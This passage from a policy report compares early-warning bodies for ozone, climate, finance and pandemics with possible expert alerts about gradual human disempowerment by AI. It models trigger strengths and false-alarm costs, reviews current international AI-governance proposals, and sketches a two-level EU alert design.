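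The excuses may well have been valid. Most authorities said they already got the information through ordinary supervision, so a separate exchange would have achieved little. The duty to explain at least produced reasons that outsiders can examine. The group that reviewed the board's work, which included some of the board's own leaders, argues that authorities also act early to avoid receiving a recommendation. That is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the recommendations that early action made unnecessary.

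The board can also recommend new legislation to the Commission. On bank branches, it asked the Commission to look for obstacles in EU law and propose amendments to remove them. The Commission did so, though it might have proposed some of the changes anyway. The AI Act doesn't give the EU's scientific panel a similar way to make the Commission say whether the law needs changing.

The duty to answer best explains why the board gets replies, but the housing warnings led to action without such a duty. National authorities could already raise banks' capital requirements, so they didn't need to wait for a parliament.

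### Eight days in January 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) can raise an alarm much faster than the other bodies. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, the WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern after consulting a committee of outside experts. The declaration comes with recommendations on matters such as surveillance and travel, but governments don't have to follow them.

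The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and couldn't agree on either day whether the outbreak was an emergency. Several members thought it was too early to declare one, and they saw a problem with regulations that allowed only a yes or a no. The committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. On 30 January the committee advised declaring an emergency, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did so the same day. Confirmed cases had risen from fewer than 600 to nearly 8,000 since the 23 January meeting.

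The members who hesitated had some reason to. Very few cases were known outside China, and a declaration can lead other governments to close their borders to the country that reported the outbreak. If that happens often, the next country to have an outbreak has a reason not to report it.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events for WHO's member states, concluded in May 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It also criticised governments' response to the declaration, calling February 2020 a lost month because too many countries waited to see what would happen instead of preparing. Many took strong measures only around 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, although the word had no legal effect under the regulations at the time.

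The committee's disagreement therefore caused a delay of about a week, while many governments took about six more weeks to respond. The second delay was more serious, and the best explanation is that governments had no obligation to respond to the alarm. The regulations required a country to justify measures that went beyond WHO's advice and significantly disrupted international travel or trade, but not to justify doing less than WHO advised.

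Member states amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for most countries. The United States rejected them. The amendments add a "pandemic emergency", a level for diseases that are spreading widely or are likely to, and that threaten to overwhelm health systems. The new level is above the existing emergency, whereas the committee in 2020 had suggested one below it for uncertain cases. The new level may give governments a clearer signal in the next pandemic, but it wouldn't have helped the experts on 23 January, who couldn't agree that the outbreak had reached even the existing level.

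### What separates the four cases

| | Ozone (2007) | Climate | Finance | Health (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About nine months from decision to expected legal effect | Two years from first report to a convention, 25 to the Paris Agreement | Over six years from one recommendation to final grades | Eight days to declare, about six weeks more before many governments acted |
| Clarity of the harm | High | High, but the worst effects are far off | A measurable build-up with uncertain timing | Low at first, then unmistakable |
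| Cost of acting | Moderate, with a fund to help poorer countries | Very high | Moderate, and falls on banks and borrowers | Very high |
| Substitutes | Available for most uses | Few in 1990, many more now | Hardly needed, since authorities can tighten rules by degrees | Few before vaccines |
| Did the recipient have to answer? | Members had to review controls at least every four years | No | Yes for recommendations, no for warnings | No |

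The 2007 ozone decision had almost every advantage, so we can't tell from it which one mattered most. The other cases help a little. In the pandemic, experts quickly raised the alarm about a fast-growing danger, but governments were still free to wait. In finance, recipients of warnings had to respond, but many could satisfy the board without changing anything.

The cost of acting seems to matter most, judging by the contrast between HCFCs and carbon dioxide. But four well-known cases are too few to settle this, and they leave out the warnings that everyone ignored and forgot.

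### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Each of these bodies could point to something that people already measured, such as ozone levels, temperatures, household debt or confirmed infections. An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol works because a government can cut its use of HCFCs by 35% from a known baseline. Nobody can yet say how much influence people have left, or what a 35% cut in a country's dependence on AI would mean. Without such a measure, experts on gradual disempowerment can't show how much is lost with each year of delay, as the IPCC did with the carbon budget.

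Substitutes are also a problem, because the obvious replacement for software that does an official's job is the official, who may be slower and more expensive. A country that kept people in charge of more decisions could fall behind one that didn't, so each country would want the others to go first. The Multilateral Fund eased a similar difficulty by paying poorer countries' extra costs, but it only had to cover the switch from one chemical to another. Limiting what people hand over to AI could mean giving up some of the productivity that made AI attractive.

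Gradual disempowerment could also affect the governments being warned, by making them less responsive to the people losing influence. Ozone depletion doesn't make ministers care less about skin cancer. Climate policy is the closest parallel. Some of Bremer and Wagner's interviewees spoke of the "capture" of UN climate meetings by businesses and governments with money in fossil fuels, so those who profit from the problem help decide the response. But governments dealing with climate change still need workers and taxpayers, who can push back.

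Late action still did some good in these cases. Governments that had wasted February 2020 could still slow the virus in March, and cutting emissions now still prevents some future warming. After a permanent loss of influence, late action might do no good.

The housing warnings are probably the most useful precedent, because they concern a slow build-up that banks and borrowers enjoy while it lasts. Authorities in all 18 countries took some action before a crash forced them to. But the ESRB could point to earlier housing crashes to show how such a build-up can end, whereas experts on gradual disempowerment have no comparable past case.

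## How much force an alert should have

When the World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020, many governments waited, and nothing obliged them to act. Lawmakers who want governments to respond sooner to warnings about AI can decide in advance what a warning will trigger. Officials can ignore a warning that triggers too little, while a mistaken warning that triggers too much can take a useful product away from people who rely on it.

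### Four strengths of trigger

Suppose experts warn that bank staff have stopped overruling the software that refuses loans. If the trigger is notice only, the finance minister receives the warning and can ignore it. Under a duty to reply, also called an act-or-explain duty, the minister has perhaps three months to act or publish reasons for not acting. A mandatory review goes further by requiring the ministry to investigate whether the lending rules need changing and report by a fixed date. The strongest trigger is an automatic provisional rule, under which a person has to decide every refusal from the following month. The rule expires after six months unless parliament makes it permanent.

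The arrangements that already exist for AI are mostly at the weak end:

| Strength | What follows an alert | Existing examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Nothing, unless the recipient chooses to act | The UN panel's reports, the British institute's letter to Burnham, California's yearly recommendations |
| Duty to reply | Action, or published reasons for inaction | None for expert bodies |
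| Mandatory review | A study of whether the rule should change, by a deadline | The AI Act's yearly review, but experts can't start it |
| Automatic provisional rule | A temporary rule, with no further decision | None |

The EU's qualified alert falls between the first two strengths, because the AI Office has to decide whether to act but doesn't have to explain a refusal. The alert is an enforcement trigger, so strengthening it would lead to more investigations but not necessarily better rules.

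According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism, the EU's ethics group can start work on its own initiative, so it can warn the Commission without being asked. Its advice still serves only as notice.

### California's yearly recommendations

State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's main law on advanced AI, requires the Department of Technology to assess new evidence and recommend to the Legislature whether to change three of the law's definitions. The department must do this by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The law currently defines a "frontier model" as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a "frontier developer" as a company that trains one, and a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million.

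Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations that is as capable as the models the law covers. The department could recommend a lower threshold, but only the Legislature could adopt it, by passing a bill. The provision doesn't require legislators to reply, hold a hearing or vote. California therefore has a notice-only trigger, but its fixed schedule at least ensures that someone reviews the question every year.

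The department has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both requirements favour simple thresholds such as computing power. They make the law predictable, but they would count against a definition based on how many people depend on a model, because nobody knows that number before release.

The department isn't required to consider the law's definition of "catastrophic risk", though it could raise the subject anyway. Gradual disempowerment would have to fit that definition, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A million people slowly losing their say over decisions about their work wouldn't qualify, because there would be no single incident.

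SB 53 imposes something like an act-or-explain duty on companies. A large developer that makes a material change to its published safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Legislators didn't impose a similar duty on themselves, which is reasonable because voters can remove them but not a company's managers.

### Counting false alarms

A stronger trigger does more good when experts are right and more harm when they are wrong, so it matters how often they are wrong. Suppose an expert body reviews 20 suspected new harms a year and two are real. A sensitive body catches 80% of the real ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A stricter body demands more evidence, so it catches 50% of the real ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

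| | Sensitive body | Stricter body |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts per year | 1.6 (80% of 2) | 1.0 (50% of 2) |
| False alerts per year | 1.8 (10% of 18) | 0.36 (2% of 18) |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 74% |
| Real harms missed per year | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The sensitive body wrongly flags only one harmless case in ten, but harmless cases are nine times as common as harmful ones, so more than half of its alerts are wrong. About three in four of the stricter body's alerts are right, but it misses half of the real harms.

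Which body is better depends on what an alert triggers. Let *B* be the benefit of a true alert and *F* the harm from a false one. The sensitive body's alerts are worth 1.6*B* − 1.8*F* a year, and the stricter body's are worth 1.0*B* − 0.36*F*. The sensitive body is better if 0.6*B* is greater than 1.44*F*, so a true alert must do more than 2.4 times as much good as a false one does harm.

With a duty to reply, a false alert wastes a few weeks of some officials' time. If that harm counts as 1 and the benefit of a true alert as 10, the sensitive body produces a net benefit of 14.2 a year and the stricter one 9.6. An automatic provisional rule could raise the benefit of a true alert to 30, but the harm of a false one might rise to 20, because companies would have to withdraw harmless products and their customers would lose them. The sensitive body's net benefit is then 12 and the stricter one's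 is 22.8.

A government could also use both standards. Suppose every alert that meets the stricter standard also meets the sensitive one. If alerts that met the stricter standard led to a provisional rule and the others only to a reply, the total would be 27.4 (22.8 from the first group, plus 0.6 × 10 − 1.44 × 1 from the second), which is higher than the total for either standard alone in these examples. The WHO's committee wanted something similar in January 2020, when it had to choose between declaring an emergency and declaring nothing.

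All of these values are invented, and the real error rates would be hard to learn. The stricter body would send only about seven alerts in five years, too few to measure its accuracy, and nobody can count the harms it missed until someone else discovers them. The result also depends on how common real harms are. If only one suspected harm in 20 were real, the benefit of a true alert would have to be about five times the harm of a false one before the sensitive body became the better choice.

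### The case for stronger triggers

The most common complaint about the present system is that it is slow. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, considers the Commission's working methods unsuited to such rapid developments. The same newsletter summarises a *New York Times* investigation by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang. They interviewed more than 20 people and found one of the widest gaps ever between a technology and the policies for it. They also reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to tighten regulation, because of what it might cost if other countries didn't follow.

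A deadline wouldn't make that decision easier, but it would stop the Commission from leaving it open indefinitely. The strongest objection is that officials can meet a deadline without achieving anything. The European Systemic Risk Board gave its highest grade to authorities that had explained why they did nothing, and a Commission that didn't want to act on AI could presumably meet its deadline with a good explanation too.

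Delay also helps companies that oppose a rule, because they can carry on without having to win the argument until someone makes a decision. Satariano and Kang found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation. If a provisional rule were in force, a company would have to persuade someone to lift it. But the company would then have good reason to lobby the experts before they voted, and 60 part-time academics may be easier to pressure than a parliament.

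The argument from harms that are hard to reverse also has support in financial regulation. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for dangers to the world's financial system. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned in a letter at the end of August 2026 that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for managing the development, release and deployment of the most advanced models. PYMNTS interpreted the letter as a call for controls before release, when a company can still fix or withhold a model.

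The argument from irreversibility is strongest for single decisions, such as the release of a model that anyone can download, because a regulator can delay the release by a month and use the time to test. People's dependence on AI doesn't begin with a single decision that a regulator can delay, and a provisional rule that begins after millions of people have changed their habits wouldn't restore what they had forgotten. In that case, irreversibility is a reason to start measuring early, but a weaker reason for an automatic ban.

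### The case against

The political scientist Robert Dahl opposed government by experts, arguing that public decisions depend on values as well as facts and that experts have no special authority on values. A scientist can measure how often people follow a chatbot's advice, but people and their representatives should decide whether they are free to follow it. The American government has a related objection to international bodies. In September 2026, it was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the UN while 20 countries called for stronger oversight, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

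Dahl's objection works well against an automatic rule that experts can trigger by themselves, but less well against a duty to reply, which leaves the decision with politicians and makes them explain it to voters. Experts who can demand a reply still gain some power over what politicians spend their time on. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union already creates a duty to reply. Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. Members of Parliament, however, have a better claim to an answer than experts whom the Commission appointed.

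Too many alerts could also make officials stop paying attention, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that an estimated 85% to 99% of alarm signals from medical devices needed no action from staff, who then turned alarms down or off. The sensitive body in the example above would have a lower rate of false alerts, 53%, but ministers have less patience than nurses and can't check the alerts themselves, as nurses can. The best response is to reserve urgent alerts for strong evidence and to publish how earlier alerts turned out, so that officials can judge how much attention to give the next one.

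An expert panel also risks capture, in which it comes to serve one group instead of the public. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, argues that the debate over AI safety obscures failures in how companies develop and deploy powerful systems, according to International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). If Mensch is right, experts who share the leading companies' view of the danger may warn about poorly understood AI systems and overlook careless management. Mensch sells a competing product, but Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, who do not, criticised the UN panel's brief on AI agents in similar terms.

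One school of thought could also capture a panel without any company paying for it. Researchers who have spent years studying runaway AI may see signs of it everywhere, including in evidence that an expert on labour markets might read as an ordinary wage dispute. This is a realistic worry for the EU panel, whose published fields of expertise include neither economics nor political science.

Supporters of stronger triggers can answer that companies lobby ministers too, so a weak trigger leaves the decision with people who are also exposed to pressure. They can also point to remedies, such as mixed membership, published evidence and a right for dissenting members to explain themselves. These are good arguments for a duty to reply, but they are less convincing for an automatic rule, because the more force an alert has, the more a company or movement gains by controlling who sends it.

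EU law limits the strongest trigger. In *Meroni* (1958), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that European institutions could give outside bodies only clearly defined executive powers, not wide discretion over policy. The treaty also reserves the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council. Lawmakers therefore couldn't let the scientific panel ban whatever AI practices it considered dangerous.

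But the court has left some room for provisional rules. In 2014 it upheld the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, to restrict short selling, in which traders bet that a price will fall. The agency can use this power only under conditions set out in the law, and each restriction expires after three months unless renewed. Lawmakers could similarly write a temporary AI rule themselves and leave an agency to determine whether its conditions are met. They could probably define such conditions for a model's hacking ability, but not yet for gradual disempowerment, because nobody knows what level of any indicator would be dangerous.

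### What the current proposals would set in motion

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, reproduced in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Von der Leyen and leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed it. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deploying models, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

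That last power would be a new kind of trigger. If experts found that a model had crossed an agreed threshold, governments would have to meet, which a report from the UN panel can't make them do. But the appeal doesn't specify who would make that finding, whether attendance would be compulsory, or what the meeting could do. The thresholds would also concern what models can do, so an AI system that takes over routine decisions in a thousand offices might be far below them.

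The United States and China were not on the published list, so a meeting of the signatories would leave out the two countries with most of the leading developers. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen did see a chance to raise global rules with American legislators after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but she didn't expect quick results.

Canada's proposal is more specific about testing. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that a global "technology stability" body like the FSB would make sense. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, raised the idea with the G7 and said the board would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The next day, The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*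 (2026) described it as a board "to regulate AI", which is a much broader role than evaluating models.

The FSB (2026) coordinates national financial authorities and promotes policies among them. It has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions but can't force any of them to adopt a policy. A technology board with the same powers could report that a model was unsafe, but a national government would have to stop the release, and most of the relevant companies answer to the US government. Bailey's letter is a good example of the FSB's methods, since he urges governments to act but can't require them to.

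T20 Italy (2021), part of a network of think tanks that advises the G20, had already proposed a Digital Stability Board that the G20 would create as it had created the FSB. Five years later, Carney was still looking for partners. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", partly because of dangers to democracy and human dignity (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). Canada's account of his meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping gave no mechanism or timetable for cooperation (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

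The board has some support in Europe. In an open letter to the EU's heads of government, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked the EU to back it. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed, according to Uuk. The letter also calls for the EU to verify what companies declare about their computing power and test results. This may be more useful for alerts, though it wouldn't create a new trigger.

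Verification could reduce both missed harms and false alerts by giving a body better evidence. Requiring more evidence before each alert also reduces false alerts, but it causes the body to miss more real harms. If the sensitive body still caught 80% of real harms but wrongly flagged only 2% of the other cases, it would send 1.6 true and 0.36 false alerts a year, so 82% of its alerts would be right. A government could more safely attach consequences to alerts that accurate.

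Companies have so far mainly made voluntary promises. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November several of them joined governments and researchers in pledging to check top models for dangerous abilities and to warn others of serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's objection that the call had no means of enforcement.

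| Proposal | What experts could set in motion | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian institution | A meeting of governments about a very capable model | Stronger than notice, if governments have to attend |
| Technology Stability Board | A published or private finding about a model before release | Notice only, if it copies the FSB |
| EU verification capacity | Checks on companies' claims | No new trigger, but better evidence for existing ones |
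| Paris Call | Shared warnings about incidents and dangerous capabilities | Notice only |

### A disempowerment alert

These proposals mostly concern dangerous models. The following design would let the EU's scientific panel send alerts at two levels about people's loss of influence, without having to name a company.

| | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A decline in people's ability to make, check or reverse decisions in one field | The same |
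| Votes needed | 20 of the panel's 60 members | 31 of 60 |
| Evidence | One measure that has worsened over at least a year | Two different kinds of measure, from at least three countries, with at least one from outside the AI industry |
| Who must answer | The Commission, in public, to Parliament and the Council | The same |
| Deadline | A reply with reasons within three months | The same reply, and a finished review within 12 months of the alert |
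| When it lapses | After two years, unless new data support it | The same |

Suppose benefits offices in five countries mix deliberate mistakes into their staff's caseload every year. In 2027 staff catch 80% of the wrong refusals, and by 2030 they catch 45%. Once a year the offices also try to process a week's cases without AI, and the share they complete falls from 60% to 30%. On 1 March 2030 the panel sends a second-level alert. The Commission must reply by 1 June and finish its review by 1 March 2031. The alert lapses on 1 March 2032 unless the panel renews it.

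The AI Act classifies software that decides on benefits as high-risk and requires human oversight, so the review would ask whether that oversight still works. The Commission could conclude that offices need clearer guidelines on testing their staff, or propose a law requiring them to keep enough trained people to manage without the software. It could also find that caseloads had doubled and that tired staff were the real problem. To address that last possibility in advance, the panel would have to include a comparison with offices whose caseloads hadn't changed.

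Staff in those offices might be the first to notice the decline, and they would risk their jobs by reporting it. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information in enforcement cases. The sources for a disempowerment alert would need similar protection.

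Dahl's objection has limited force against this design because the experts can demand an answer and a review but can't make a rule. *Meroni* shouldn't be an obstacle either, since the Commission keeps its discretion over what to propose. If the Commission missed a deadline, Parliament could make its own request under Article 225, which the Commission would also have to answer.

Alarm fatigue would depend on how the panel behaved. If it sent alerts at the rates in the earlier example, about seven would be open at any time, including roughly three at the second level. The Commission could handle that number. But if members used the 20-vote level to publicise every worry, officials would soon send the same standard reply to every alert.

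The design is weaker against capture. Evidence from outside the industry makes it harder for companies to shape an alert, but the Commission would still appoint the panel and decide whether to renew its members' terms. The panel would also need economists and political scientists to judge this kind of evidence. It could get a second view from the AI Act's Advisory Forum. Uuk reports that the forum discussed AI companions in November as a possible subject for its advice. Publishing the forum's comments alongside each alert would show whether people outside the panel's usual circle found the alert convincing.

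The design's biggest weakness is that it is slow. Experts would need a year to show a decline, and the Commission could take another year for its review. The AI Omnibus took about eight months to pass and the original Act took three years, so a new rule would arrive between 32 months and five years after the first measurement. If offices were already collecting the data when the problem began, the delay would fall to between 20 months and four years.

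Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act to make these duties binding. The Commission could introduce the weakest part without an amendment by promising to answer the panel's published opinions within three months. The panel can already write such opinions about the effects of AI on society, and answering each one would take the Commission a few weeks of staff time.
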